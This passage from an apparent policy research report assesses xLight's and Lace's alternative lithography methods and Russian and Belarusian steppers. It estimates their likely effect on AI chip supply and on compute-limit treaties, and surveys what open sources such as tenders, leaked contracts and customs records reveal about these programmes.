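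However, by SemiAnalysis' figure those 16 scanners would produce more than $10 billion worth of wafers a year, so the electricity saved is worth only about 0.5% of their output. In ASML's design a broken source stops one scanner, but a one-day failure of xLight's shared source could hold up wafers worth about $28 million, and two such days would cancel the year's saving. xLight's laser therefore has to be extremely reliable, or each plant needs a spare.

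ASML's own progress also weakens the case for replacing its source. In February 2026 the company demonstrated a 1,000-watt plasma source, which van Gerven (2026), in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*, expects to support 400 to 500 wafers an hour eventually. To match that at 16 scanners, xLight would have to deliver 16 kilowatts of EUV light, even if none were lost on the way. By comparison, a Chinese start-up's prototype had reached 15 watts by October (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). *Ousted Intel CEO Gelsinger joins alternative EUV source technology developer* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that ASML had evaluated and rejected an earlier free-electron laser design, though xLight's approach is different. In September *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech* (Shilov, 2026) reported that ASML was staying with plasma.

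xLight's strongest argument is that it can change the wavelength, which tin plasma cannot easily do. But at 2 nm nobody yet makes production mirrors or masks, much as Russia would find at 11.2 nm. There is also a statistical problem. At a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, about 2,000 photons of 13.5 nm light fall on a square 10 nm on a side. A photon of 2 nm light carries nearly seven times as much energy, so the same dose contains only about 300. Photons arrive at random, and the typical variation from one square to the next rises from about 2% to about 6%, which makes the edges of lines rougher. Restoring the original uniformity would take nearly seven times the dose and use up much of the extra power. Substrate's X-rays face the same problem to the extent that their wavelength is shorter than ASML's.

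Elon Musk has shown interest in free-electron lasers for Terafab, his planned chip plant in Texas. TrendForce notes that the plant would probably still depend on ASML, because a lithography machine also needs optics, masks and control systems.

### Lace's atom beam

Lace, founded in Bergen in 2023, prints with helium atoms instead of light. Atoms also behave as waves, with a wavelength given by:

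λ = h / (m × v)

h is Planck's constant, m is the atom's mass and v is its speed. A helium atom moving at about 1,000 metres per second has a wavelength of 0.1 nm. Cherney and Nellis, reporting for Reuters in March 2026, gave 0.1 nm as the width of Lace's beam, but they compared it with the 13.5 nm of ASML's light, so it is almost certainly the wavelength.

The main attraction of using atoms is that their motion carries far less energy than a photon of the same wavelength. At 0.1 nm, a photon carries about 12,400 electronvolts, enough to scatter electrons widely through the resist and blur the pattern, while a helium atom's motion carries about 0.02 electronvolts. Lace uses metastable helium atoms, which are in a long-lived excited state and release about 20 electronvolts of stored energy when they touch a surface. This is enough to change the resist, and it does not depend on the wavelength.

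Atoms cannot pass through glass, so the mask has to be a thin membrane with real holes in it. In the simpler method, called proximity printing, the membrane sits close to the wafer and acts as a stencil. A stencil cannot print a complete ring, because the piece in the middle would fall out. *Nanometer resolution mask lithography with matter waves* (2018) proposed solving this with an array of holes that need not look like the circuit. The atom waves spreading out from the holes reinforce each other only where the pattern should appear. The paper showed by calculation that such masks could produce arbitrary patterns with nanometre resolution.

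Lace has shown much coarser results. *Lace Lithography Replaces EUV Lithography With 10x Smaller Atom Beams*, an article on an investment site, quotes the abstract of the firm's February 2026 conference paper. Lace made holes as small as 50 nm by proximity printing, and regular lines that repeat every 100 nm (a half pitch of 50 nm) by diffraction. ASML's standard EUV machines can print lines that repeat every 26 nm, and even its 193 nm immersion machines can print lines that repeat every 76 nm. The finer, arbitrary patterns in Lace's paper are simulations.

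FabouLACE, an EU project to develop the method, has a target of 2 nm, according to the EU's research database, CORDIS. That is 25 times finer than the holes Lace has shown. One obstacle is that atoms are attracted to the edges of the holes they pass through. *Atomic diffraction by nanoholes in hexagonal boron nitride* (2024), a modelling paper with an author from Lace, explains that this attraction becomes significant for very small holes or slow atoms and limits how small the holes in a given mask can be. The paper studies helium and a one-atom-thick membrane because the attraction between them is weak. A production mask would also need an enormous number of accurate holes in a fragile membrane, and they would have to stay clean.

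The most favourable outside comment comes from John Petersen, Imec's scientific director of lithography, who told Reuters that the method could make features ten times smaller, to an "almost unimaginable" degree. He was describing what the beam could do in principle. Petersen knows the field well, but Imec is not entirely independent. eeNews Europe's *Lace Lithography uses atoms to go beyond EUVL* reports that Imec is responsible for monitoring and validating the technology in the EU project.

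FabouLACE had a budget of €2.5 million and was due to end on 30 November 2026. Its first report, CORDIS's *Dispersion force masked-based helium atom lithography*, says that the computational work was done by late 2024 and the experimental equipment was nearly complete. Lace raised $40 million (€40 million according to van Gerven) in March 2026 from investors including Microsoft's venture fund and funds linked to the Norwegian and Spanish states. It aims to put a test tool in a pilot plant around 2029 and, according to eeNews Europe, to reach the market by 2031.

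### Sanctioned states and new firms compared

The two groups have development budgets of a similar size, though their circumstances are otherwise quite different. Russia's contract for a 130 nm stepper is worth about $69 million, more than Lace's latest round but less than Substrate's or xLight's funding.

Russia and Belarus are copying technology that others got working decades ago. They know that a 130 nm stepper is possible, roughly what it contains and who would use it. Sanctions give them customers who will accept a slow or expensive machine, but also make it harder to get parts and expertise.

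The new firms can use some of the best facilities in the world. xLight will test its source on ASML scanners in Albany, Lace has access to Imec, and Substrate reports having used national laboratories. But their methods may not work in production, and their intended customers can already buy a machine that works. A leading plant has no reason to accept poor overlay or frequent breakdowns from a new supplier. Mapper Lithography failed even though the physics behind its machine was plausible.

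Russia will almost certainly be first to put a new machine into routine use, with its 350 nm stepper. xLight looks most likely to be first to affect the production of leading chips, because it has to replace only one part of a machine that already works. EUV took about six years to go from pilot machines to production. At that pace, a 2028 xLight prototype would lead to production use in 2034, though it could be quicker because the scanner already exists.

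The same six years would put Lace in production in about 2035, four years later than its target. Substrate's schedule is harder to judge, but on the public evidence it is unlikely to have a complete new machine for leading chips before 2030. Even so, at least one of these firms seems more likely than Russia to have a leading-edge machine by 2040, because they are trying several independent methods and only one has to succeed.

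### What the three suppliers' records would miss

Records from ASML, Nikon and Canon would not include Substrate's machines or Russian steppers. The United States could require Substrate under domestic law to declare its machines, but inspectors would have to rely on Russia and Belarus to declare theirs honestly.

If scanners used xLight's light source, the registry would still have the right number of machines but could be wrong about how much they can produce. If 16 scanners went from 160 wafers an hour, Chkhalo's figure for an ASML machine, to 400, they would do the work of 40 of the old ones with no new deliveries. ASML would probably know about the change, since it is giving xLight basic support, as van Gerven (2025) reports in *XLight gets federal boost for EUV source*. An upgrade to ASML's own 1,000-watt source would have a similar effect, so a register of machines should record the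 power of each light source and keep that figure up to date.

A Lace machine uses atoms rather than light, so it could fall outside lists that sort machines by wavelength, with EUV in the top tier. A registry that covers any machine that prints a circuit pattern onto a wafer would include it.

Governments already hold other records on firms like these. Lace has received EU grants and money from state-linked investors. The Cabinet Office's *Acquisition of patent applications and associated know-how* (2026), a UK national-security decision from August 2026, concerns Lace's acquisition of atom-beam lithography patents from the University of Birmingham. The decision identifies the buyer, the seller and the technology about three years before Lace expects to have a test tool in a plant.

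## Could any of these machines matter for the supply of AI chips?

None of the machines built so far would add noticeably to the world's supply of AI chips. On generous assumptions, the chips one Russian 350 nm stepper could make in a year would have about as much computing power as 19 Nvidia H100 processors. In late 2025 the main chip designers shipped that much every 33 seconds. A 130 nm machine would provide about 65 times as much computing power, but its chips would need nearly 100 times as much electricity as H100s for the same work. These machines could matter more under a treaty than in the market, because some draft treaties set limits so low that a cluster of older-generation chips could exceed them.

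### What one stepper could produce

If a plant keeps ZNTC's STP-350 busy 60% of the time at 43 wafers an hour and each wafer needs 25 exposures, the machine can finish about 9,040 wafers a year (43 × 8,760 × 0.6 / 25). If each of the roughly 50 fields on a 200-millimetre wafer became one large working chip, the plant would make about 452,000 chips a year.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, converts chips to H100-equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit operations they can perform per second. The reference value is 1,979 trillion for one H100, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Nobody has made a modern AI chip at 350 nm, so its performance has to be estimated, here from the number of transistors and the clock speed:

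E = C × (T / 80 billion) × (f / 1.83 GHz)

E is the yearly output in H100-equivalents, C is the number of chips made each year, T is the number of transistors on each chip and f is the clock speed. An H100 has 80 billion transistors on an 814-square-millimetre die and runs at up to 1.83 GHz.

The other values come from the makers' specifications for real processors. AMD's K6, which Tom's Hardware lists among the 350 nm processors of the 1990s, had 8.8 million transistors on 162 square millimetres. A chip of the same density filling a whole field would have about 26 million. The 130 nm example is an early version of Intel's Pentium 4, with 55 million transistors on 146 square millimetres. The 90 and 65 nm examples are two Nvidia graphics processors, which are more closely related to today's AI chips.

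| Node | Example | Transistors per mm² | Clock speed | H100-equivalents per machine per year | Time the industry took to ship as much in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 nm | AMD K6 | 54,000 | 0.23 GHz | 19 | 33 seconds |
| 130 nm | Intel Pentium 4 | 377,000 | 2.2 GHz | 1,240 | 36 minutes |
| 90 nm | Nvidia GeForce 8800 GTX | 1.4 million | 1.35 GHz | 2,840 | 83 minutes |
| 65 nm | Nvidia GeForce GTX 280 | 2.4 million | 1.3 GHz | 4,710 | 2.3 hours |

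The last column uses shipments for the fourth quarter of 2025. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's shipments at 2.96 million H100-equivalents, or 65.5% of the total, which implies a total of about 4.5 million. Huawei, the smallest of the five designers listed, shipped 132,000, and a 130 nm stepper could not match even that in a century. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that Google's AI chips alone accounted for 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. The times in the table would therefore be less than half as long today.

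These estimates are probably far too high for the old nodes. They assume that every chip works, that finer chips need no more exposures than coarse ones, and that the 90 and 65 nm machines, which have not yet been built, will run as fast as the STP-350. The most generous assumption is that each transistor does as much useful work per clock tick as one in an H100, which has circuits designed for AI arithmetic.

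The GeForce 8800 GTX shows roughly how much that last assumption matters. Its chip measures 484 square millimetres, exactly one field of the Russian stepper, and performed about 346 billion 32-bit operations a second. Matching one H100's 8-bit rate would take about 5,700 of these chips, so a year's output would be worth 79 H100-equivalents, about 1/36 of the table's figure for 90 nm. A modern design would close much of this gap by using 8-bit numbers and dedicated circuits for multiplying matrices. A competent new design at 90 nm would therefore yield between 79 and 2,840 H100-equivalents a year.

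The calculation also leaves out memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, while a large memory chip of the 350 nm era held 64 megabits, so matching one H100 would take 10,000 such chips. A state could use imported memory instead, but connecting thousands of slow processors to it would still be difficult. Epoch AI warns that paper specifications are an imperfect guide to real performance even for modern chips, and they would be a worse guide for 350 nm processors.

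### The electricity problem

Old chips need far more energy per operation because their larger transistors take more charge to switch and run at higher voltages. The table gives a rough estimate of the electricity cost, based on the rated power of the same four processors scaled to the size of a full field. It assumes that the chips run continuously, that electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and, as before, that the old chips have a modern design.

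| Node | Power per H100-equivalent | Multiple of an H100 | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 nm | 2,000 kW | 2,900 | $1.8 million |
| 130 nm | 67 kW | 95 | $58,000 |
| 90 nm | 25 kW | 35 | $22,000 |
| 65 nm | 19 kW | 27 | $17,000 |
| H100 | 0.7 kW | 1 | $600 |

Epoch AI puts the average purchase price of an H100 at $25,000. At 130 nm, a year's electricity would cost more than twice as much as buying the H100. Supplying 1% of the computing power that the industry was adding each year in late 2025 would take about 146 of the 130 nm machines, and each year's output of chips would need another 12 gigawatts of power. By comparison, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts the capacity of all the world's AI data centres in late 2025 at roughly tens of gigawatts.

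*AI Chips*, a 2020 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reached a similar conclusion. It estimated that using older AI chips instead of the best ones raised overall costs at least tenfold, mainly because of energy rather than the price of the chips. In the report's model, a large chip cost slightly more at 5 nm ($238) than at 7 nm ($233), according to *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000*. The model predates the H100, and its exact numbers are now only of historical interest.

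There is a serious argument that newer nodes matter less than this suggests. *Defying Moore*, an article in a computing journal, compares nodes from 16 to 3 nm and argues that a chip specialised for AI and made at 12 nm could outperform Nvidia's H100. It calculates that moving the same design from 12 to 3 nm speeds up large language models by at most 2.9 times, although an 8-fold gain is the conventional expectation. The reason is that part of the work consists of waiting for memory, and smaller transistors do not make memory faster:

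speedup = 1 / (m + a / s + l / q)

Here m, a and l are the shares of time that the older chip spends on memory transfers, arithmetic and delay-limited operations. The newer chip does the arithmetic s times faster and the delay-limited operations q times faster. With 26% of the time going to memory transfers, the speedup cannot exceed about 3.8, even if everything else becomes instant.

This argument is persuasive at 12 nm but not at 130 nm. Suppose an H100 spends half its time on arithmetic and half on memory. A 130 nm chip of the same size would take about 217 times as long to do the arithmetic, so even with equally fast memory the task would take about 109 times as long. The old chip would spend nearly all its time on arithmetic, where smaller transistors help most. A plant at 14 or 12 nm could make useful AI chips, but the older Russian machines are still far from being able to produce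 at those nodes.

### Could repeated exposures make up for a coarse machine?

Chipmakers print patterns finer than their machines can resolve in one exposure by printing every second line first and then the lines in between. This halves the pitch, the distance over which the pattern repeats. A machine that resolves 130 nm lines with 130 nm gaps prints at a pitch of 260 nm, and two interleaved exposures reduce it to 130 nm.

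Double exposure has worked well on good machines. For its 45 nm generation, Intel exposed some critical layers twice on 193 nm scanners that had no water under the lens. A capable 193 nm machine might therefore reach one or two generations beyond its rating. Reaching 7 nm with a machine rated for 130 nm would be much harder. The finest wiring on a 7 nm chip has a pitch of about 40 nm, so a machine limited to a 260 nm pitch would need seven exposures for a single layer. The plant would also have to narrow each printed line from 130 nm to about 20 nm without breaking it.

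Seven exposures make overlay error a severe problem, because neighbouring lines come from different exposures and any misalignment changes the gap between them. ZNTC has not published an overlay figure for its 130 nm machine. If the error is a fifth of the smallest feature, as on Nikon's 350 nm stepper, it would be about 26 nm, more than the intended 20 nm gap.

A simple calculation gives a sense of the losses. Makers often quote overlay as three standard deviations, so 26 nm means a standard deviation of about 8.7 nm. Assume that each exposure must land within 5 nm of its target, which keeps every gap at least half its intended width. One exposure would succeed about 44% of the time. All seven would succeed together in about 0.3% of fields:

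0.436⁷ ≈ 0.003

That yield is for one layer, and a 7 nm chip has many. With an overlay of 4 nm, the same calculation gives 99.9%. A better stage would therefore help such a plant more than any number of extra exposures.

A plant can avoid some of this with a self-aligning method. The plant coats the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then removes the original line, leaving two thinner ones. Three rounds would reduce a 260 nm pitch to about 33 nm without printing new lines in between. But the method produces only regular rows of lines, and a circuit needs those lines cut at chosen points and joined to the layers above and below. A hole 130 nm wide would span three lines at a 40 nm pitch. Chemical treatment can shrink the hole, but a 26 nm alignment error would still often put it on the wrong line.

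The extra steps would also reduce yield and output. Suppose a 7 nm chip has 20 layers that each need seven exposures and 40 that need only one, for a total of 180 exposures. If each exposure and the etching that follows it spoil 0.5% of the chips, only 41% survive, compared with 88% for a chip with 25 exposures. The machine's annual output would fall from 9,040 wafers to about 1,260. These assumptions are illustrative, but the overlay problem would remain even if they were much more favourable.

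### Printing the coarse layers of advanced chips

Chipmakers could instead use a low-resolution machine alongside better ones, to print the layers of advanced chips that don't need fine detail. For example, the thick upper wiring layers that distribute power can have lines hundreds of nanometres wide, so a 350 nm stepper could print some of them.

Measured by the number of chips it would help to make, an STP-350 stepper's contribution would be very large. AI chipmakers use 300-millimetre wafers, which have 2.25 times the area of the wafers the STP-350 accepts. A version adapted to the larger size would expose about 19 wafers an hour, or 100,000 a year at 60% utilisation. If each wafer had ten coarse layers, one stepper could print those layers on 10,000 wafers a year. Each wafer holds about 60 chips the size of an H100, so the machine would help to make 600,000 of them a year, compared with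 the equivalent of 19 if it worked alone.

The plant would still have made almost as many chips without the Russian STP-350 stepper, because much faster machines for coarse layers are cheap and widely available. The STP-350 would add to supply only where a plant had modern scanners but could not obtain an ordinary 365 nm machine. Russian plants have trouble buying ordinary machines, but none is known to have modern scanners. The STP-350 might help them make more 130 or 90 nm chips, which would be useful for industry and weapons but would hardly affect AI.

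Extra lithography capacity might not have increased the supply of AI chips even at the leading plants. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic chips, which do the calculating, but over 90% of the supply of high-bandwidth memory and of the packaging that joins memory to logic. If those shares still hold, a brighter light source from xLight could speed up the printing of logic chips without producing many more finished AI processors. The light source would matter more once the supply of memory and packaging had grown enough to match, or if memory makers used it too.

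### Packaging

An AI processor consists of several chips in one package. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* describes the usual arrangement, in which logic and memory chips sit side by side on a silicon interposer, a thin slice of silicon whose dense wiring connects them. Packaging was the main bottleneck for AI chips in late 2024 and early 2025.

An interposer's wiring is far coarser than the logic chip's, typically around half a micrometre or more, so a 350 nm stepper has enough resolution. About seven interposers of roughly 2,600 square millimetres, three times the largest area a standard scanner prints at once, would fit on a 200-millimetre wafer. If each wafer needed eight exposures, the STP-350 could process 28,000 wafers a year. That would yield nearly 200,000 interposers, each for a processor more powerful than an H100.

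This is the only way the existing Russian machine could, in theory, affect a meaningful number of AI chips. But the stepper would have to join at least six fields to print one interposer, and the wires would have to meet at every boundary. Packaging plants normally use 300-millimetre wafers, which hold about three times as many interposers of this size as the stepper's 200-millimetre wafers. The industry is also moving to much larger packages. TrendForce reports that TSMC plans to produce one in 2028 with 14 times the area of a full scanner field, holding about ten large logic chips and 20 stacks of memory. Only one interposer of that size would fit on a 200-millimetre wafer, and the STP-350 would have to join about 25 fields to print it.

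A packaging plant also needs memory and logic chips to package. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI logic chips. A sanctioned state that managed to obtain both could probably also obtain a packaging stepper, which is much less specialised. TSMC has nearly doubled its packaging capacity in each of the past three years, so any shortage that a newcomer might have filled is shrinking.

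### Experience that leads to better machines

The STP-350 may be valuable to Russia mainly for what its builders learn from it. Tom's Hardware judged that it was primarily meant as a base for more capable versions, and the 130 nm machine supports that view. A team that can build a 193 nm laser, a matching lens and an accurate stage has begun to acquire the skills needed to build immersion scanners, which also use 193 nm light.

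The remaining technical steps are large. An immersion scanner for 38 nm features needs about twice the numerical aperture of a 130 nm machine, and its builders would also have to master scanning and 300-millimetre wafers. Barnett notes that new chipmaking processes have taken decades to mature. A programme copying known technology should move faster than the pioneers did, but Russia's record so far gives little reason to expect it to move much faster.

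If the effort did succeed, it could supply much more computing power than a 130 nm plant. According to the scaling figures in *Defying Moore*, a 16 nm chip has about 5.3 times fewer transistors per unit of area than a 5 nm-generation chip like the H100, and each transistor switches about 2.5 times more slowly. Together, these make a 13-fold difference, so a 300-millimetre wafer at 16 nm would carry the equivalent of four or five H100s. Russia plans a 14 nm plant by 2036. If it processed 3,000 wafers a month at roughly this density, it could produce about 170,000 H100-equivalents a year. That would be less than 1% of the industry's output at the late-2025 rate, and a much smaller share by 2036 if growth continues.

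A 28 nm plant would fall between the two. Tony Huang, an analyst at the research firm DIGITIMES, estimates in I-Connect007's *Advanced Packaging Key to AI Chip Performance as Moore's Law Slows* (2025) that going from 28 nm to TSMC's coming A16 process increases computing density about 80-fold, or 320-fold with advanced packaging. Even so, thousands of wafers a month at 28 nm would yield enough computing power to concern a treaty body. Such plants would probably rely on imported scanners at first, so domestic lithography experience is likely to affect the supply of AI chips only after 2036, if at all.

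### How low would a treaty's limit have to be?

A treaty could forbid amounts of computing power too small to matter commercially. Covert plants cannot make frontier AI chips today, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect simpler plants to become sufficient as AI developers learn to do more with less computing power and treaties need lower limits. They add that, at any given limit, a data centre is smaller and harder to find than the plant that supplied its chips.

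Proposals to limit AI training set very different thresholds, measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, Al Ramiah and colleagues set the limit at 10²⁵, and Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre, in separate proposals, set it at 10²⁷. An H100 running for a year at 40% of its peak 8-bit rate performs about 2.5 × 10²² operations, so 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 40 H100s one year, and 10²⁷ would take about 40,000.

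About 12 days of output from a single 130 nm stepper could in theory supply enough chips for a year-long 10²⁴ training run. Electricity is the tighter constraint for anyone who wants to stay hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect. This threshold comes from one open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The table estimates how much training each kind of chip could do in a year at a site drawing just under 10 megawatts, allowing 1 kilowatt for each H100, including its cooling and other equipment. The last column assumes that designers close none of the 36-fold gap between the 2006 graphics chip and a modern design.

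| Chips | Largest hidden cluster, in H100-equivalents | Training per year, modern design (FLOP) | Training per year, 2006-style design (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | – |
| 65 nm | 370 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²³ |
| 90 nm | 280 | 7 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²³ |
| 130 nm | 105 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 7 × 10²² |
| 350 nm | 3 | 9 × 10²² | 2 × 10²¹ |

Chips from 130 to 65 nm would therefore begin to matter if the limit were set between about 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP, depending on how good the design was. The limit Scher and colleagues propose is already in this range. If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, a hidden cluster of 130 nm chips would need about 380 years for one forbidden run. Chips made at 350 nm would matter only if the limit were below about 10²³ FLOP, and the plant would need about two months to supply even the three H100-equivalents that fit under 10 megawatts.

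Limits could fall through this range fairly soon. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over six years at the slowest of those rates, or in less than two at the fastest. A treaty that also restricted AI research, as Scher and colleagues propose, should slow the decline. Russia may have a few 130 nm machines in use by the end of the decade, which could be when limits are falling through this range.

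Building the cluster would still be extremely awkward. The 105 H100-equivalents would take about 38,000 full-field chips, each performing about 5 trillion operations a second, plus memory and a fast network to connect them. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 processors, so the builders would face the engineering problems of a frontier data centre to get the computing power of a small university cluster. Their chips would probably achieve well under 40% of peak performance, which would lower the relevant limit further.

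Hiding modern chips would be far easier. About 105 H100s would cost $2.6 million, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that 100 fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling equipment outside. They estimate that on the order of a million AI chips are unaccounted for worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. As long as such stocks exist, a state has almost no reason to train AI on 130 nm chips. The old nodes would become attractive only if a treaty effectively cut off the supply of new modern chips and lasted long enough for the hidden ones to wear out.

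In that situation, the plant might no longer be easier to find than the data centre. The 38,000 chips need about 770 wafers, which one stepper could process in a month. Measured by wafer area, that is less than Mapper's small sensor plant can handle in a year. The cluster would draw nearly 10 megawatts continuously, about 95 times as much as H100s would need for the same computing power. Inspectors would probably be more likely to notice the electricity use than the wafer production.

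The plant might not need to be secret. Scher and colleagues' definition of AI chips covers only those made at 28 nm or finer, so a 130 nm plant could openly produce AI processors that fall outside it. Their ban on large training runs would still apply, but the controls on chips and production would not. Defining AI chips by performance instead of node would close this gap without requiring inspectors to monitor every old plant. A treaty with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP or higher could safely leave 130 nm machines out of its registry for now, but with a limit of 10²⁴ there would be a reasonable case for including them.

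## What can outsiders learn about a programme that publishes little?

Outsiders can usually learn from open sources that a lithography machine exists, who built it and what it is meant to print. It is much harder to learn how many machines there are or how well they work. For Russia and Belarus, the most informative evidence has come from documents written for a practical purpose, such as hiring a carrier or selling a machine. Speeches and headlines have been the least reliable, mainly because they overstate the machines' progress.

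### Procurement notices and the state catalogue

CNews learned that prototypes of ZNTC's 150 nm electron-beam machine existed from a June 2026 tender for moving them. The tender is good evidence that they exist, because the issuer needed a quotation for transporting them and had little reason to exaggerate, but it does not show that the machine works.

Procurement notices can also show what a programme lacks. Russia's state procurement site has listed a project, code-named Luchnik, to develop a tool that measures overlay, the misalignment between layers, on 150 and 200 mm wafers. ZNTC quotes the throughput of its 350 nm stepper, the STP-350, for the same wafer sizes. Russian plants therefore probably had no domestic instrument for checking overlay, though the ministry may have wanted to replace an imported one that still worked.

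A tender notice describes what the buyer hopes to get, and the target can change later, as it did for ZNTC's second stepper. Notices also give a skewed picture of demand, because Russian law allows closed tenders for secret purchases.

The STP-350 also appears in Russia's state catalogue of industrial products, according to Frontier India's *Russia Unveils Domestic 350-nm Chip Lithography Machine in Industrial Catalog*. State bodies often use the catalogue to choose equipment for publicly funded projects, so ZNTC had good reason to get its machine listed early. The entry gives Russia as the country of origin, but this is based on the manufacturer's declaration, and nobody has independently checked how much of the machine comes from Russia. Given Planar's role, the stated origin is probably the least trustworthy part of the entry.

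The entry's most useful detail for an inspector may be a product code ending in "TU", the usual Russian abbreviation for a manufacturer's technical specification. An inspector could request the specification by that number.

Most descriptions of the stepper omit its overlay, but Frontier India gives an alignment error of about 90 nm. That is a quarter of the stepper's smallest feature, compared with a fifth for Nikon's stepper. Frontier India attributes the figure only to "reports" and does not give the test conditions, so an inspector could follow it up but could not rely on it as a measurement.

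### Speeches and the trade press

Ministers are useful sources on budgets and deadlines, which they partly control, but they are less careful when describing equipment. Shpak, for example, called the first stepper a scanner. They also tend to use superlatives. In January 2026 President Alexander Lukashenko opened a centre at Planar for mask-making equipment. www1.ru (2026) reported that no country can develop and make the full range of laser equipment that mask production requires. Planar competes with American and Japanese firms for some of this equipment, so the claim depends heavily on the words "full range". The centre's location and its stated level, 90 nm, would be more useful for a registry.

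Officials' slides can be more informative than their speeches. CNews learned from a presentation by Valery Piven, who heads the industry ministry's machine-tool department, that Russian firms and Planar are developing nine machines together. Seven are probably the mask-making machines that Dexter lists, and the other two may be the steppers. CNews gives 2025 for the mask pattern generator and 2024 for the tool that checks finished patterns, whereas Dexter lists most of the seven as due in 2026. The earlier years might be when the projects began.

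The story of the electron-beam machine changed as outlets retold it. CNews reported that Russia had "created" the machine and that prototypes were in testing. Dexter (2026) states in the title of *Россия создала собственный литограф, он позволяет выпускать 150-нанометровые чипы* that the machine can produce 150 nm chips, but the article describes two prototypes undergoing about four months of tests and says the method is unsuitable for mass production. A Ukrainian outlet, 24 Kanal (2026), ran the headline that Russia was trying to hide the machine from Ukraine, which is hard to reconcile with a public tender. These reports all seem to come from the same notice, so together they count as one piece of evidence.

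Pictures can mislead too. Dexter illustrated the article with an image made by ChatGPT, and a later article about the STP-350 has one made by Gemini. Both captions disclose this, but copies may circulate without the captions. Nobody can work out a machine's size or layout from such an image.

### Papers and patents

Research papers are most useful when they report measurements, as Chkhalo does for EUV mirrors. The papers usually cover components, so a good paper on mirrors is weak evidence of a working machine.

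Manufacturers' own articles need more caution. According to an article on electronics.ru about KBTEM-OMO, the design bureau associated with Planar, the bureau's equipment matches the world level and beats the best foreign products on some measures. The article also names a stepper model, the EM-5084B1, which is more useful to a registry than those claims. A leaked contract, described below, covers the EM-5084BM, evidently a closely related model, so the published name makes the contract somewhat easier to believe.

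Patents can identify engineers and the problems they are working on. However, an inventor can patent a machine by describing it, without building a working one. A state can also keep a design secret by not applying for a patent.

### Customs data and sanctions lists

Outsiders learned about the trade in spare parts for Russia's old ASML machines from customs records, but these records are much less useful for following Planar because Russia and Belarus belong to the same customs union. A stepper can travel from Minsk to Zelenograd without an ordinary customs declaration.

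Declared values can also be wrong. *РФ получает авиашины и американские модули в обход санкций через Беларусь* (BlackSeaNews, 2026) reports that the transit route through Belarus lets suppliers understate them. An analyst who uses price to tell whole machines from spare parts might then mistake an undervalued stepper for a part such as a lens.

The United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Ukraine have all sanctioned Planar. Their lists help researchers match company names and addresses, but they are not inventories of equipment. Sanctions also push a company to hide its purchases. In August 2026, for example, BlackSeaNews described contracts showing that a roofing manufacturer in Grodno had supplied Planar with machine-vision cameras from XIMEA, a German-Slovak firm. The supply documents also mention precision gearboxes from a French brand. The cameras could have gone into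 several kinds of equipment that Planar makes, so researchers can infer little from them about how many steppers it builds.

### Leaked files and weapons debris

BELPOL, a group of former Belarusian security officers opposed to Lukashenko's government, obtained the contracts with the roofing firm. It also obtained contracts for dozens of Planar machines that went to Kremniy EL, a chip plant in the Russian city of Bryansk, between 2022 and 2025. Pozirk's *Ukraine’s strike on Kremniy EL obliterates equipment supplied by Belarus’ Płanar* reports that the group published one contract, for four EM-5084BM steppers worth $3.9 million. Each cost about $975,000, roughly a fifth of the price of an STP-350.

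Most of those dozens of machines may not be steppers. Reform.news' *Planar Equipment Used at Russian Plant Kremniy El Attacked by Ukraine* lists systems for mounting chips, inspecting masks for defects and correcting those defects with lasers. It adds that the equipment handles 100 and 150 mm wafers at the 800 nm node. This fits Planar's account of its earlier stepper sales to Russia.

BELPOL has a political interest in exposing this trade and chooses which documents to release. Outsiders cannot easily rule out a forgery. But the model name, price and node all fit what Planar has published, and the details are specific enough for an inspector to check with both buyer and seller. The contract is probably the best public evidence about any Belarusian stepper sale.

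Outsiders can learn more about chips than about lithography machines from investigations of Integral, the Belarusian chipmaker. Belarus Files' *Deadly chips* (2025), produced with the journalism network OCCRP, found that Integral had supplied Russia with over six million chips between March 2022 and June 2024, through intermediaries in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Turkey and China. The Moscow Times (2025) cites a Ukrainian serviceman who examines missile electronics and found Integral chips, some made in 2023, in several missile types. The 2023 chips are fairly direct evidence that Integral's plant was working that year.

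The delivery of six million chips over 28 months does not show how many lithography machines Integral has. If each 150 mm wafer yields 1,500 small working chips and needs 20 exposures, six million chips take 4,000 wafers and 80,000 exposures. A single machine as fast as the STP-350 could do that in about 53 days, so Integral could have made the chips with one stepper or with ten.

### Satellite images

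CIA's *Minsk Radio Plant 'Molotov' Minsk, USSR* (1956) shows that analysts were using aerial photographs to study electronics factories in Minsk before satellites existed. Overhead images can reveal construction, new power lines, cooling equipment and deliveries, so they should be useful for finding a large new chip plant. They are of little use for counting steppers, which are indoors, and a workshop that assembles a few machines a year could look like any other industrial building.

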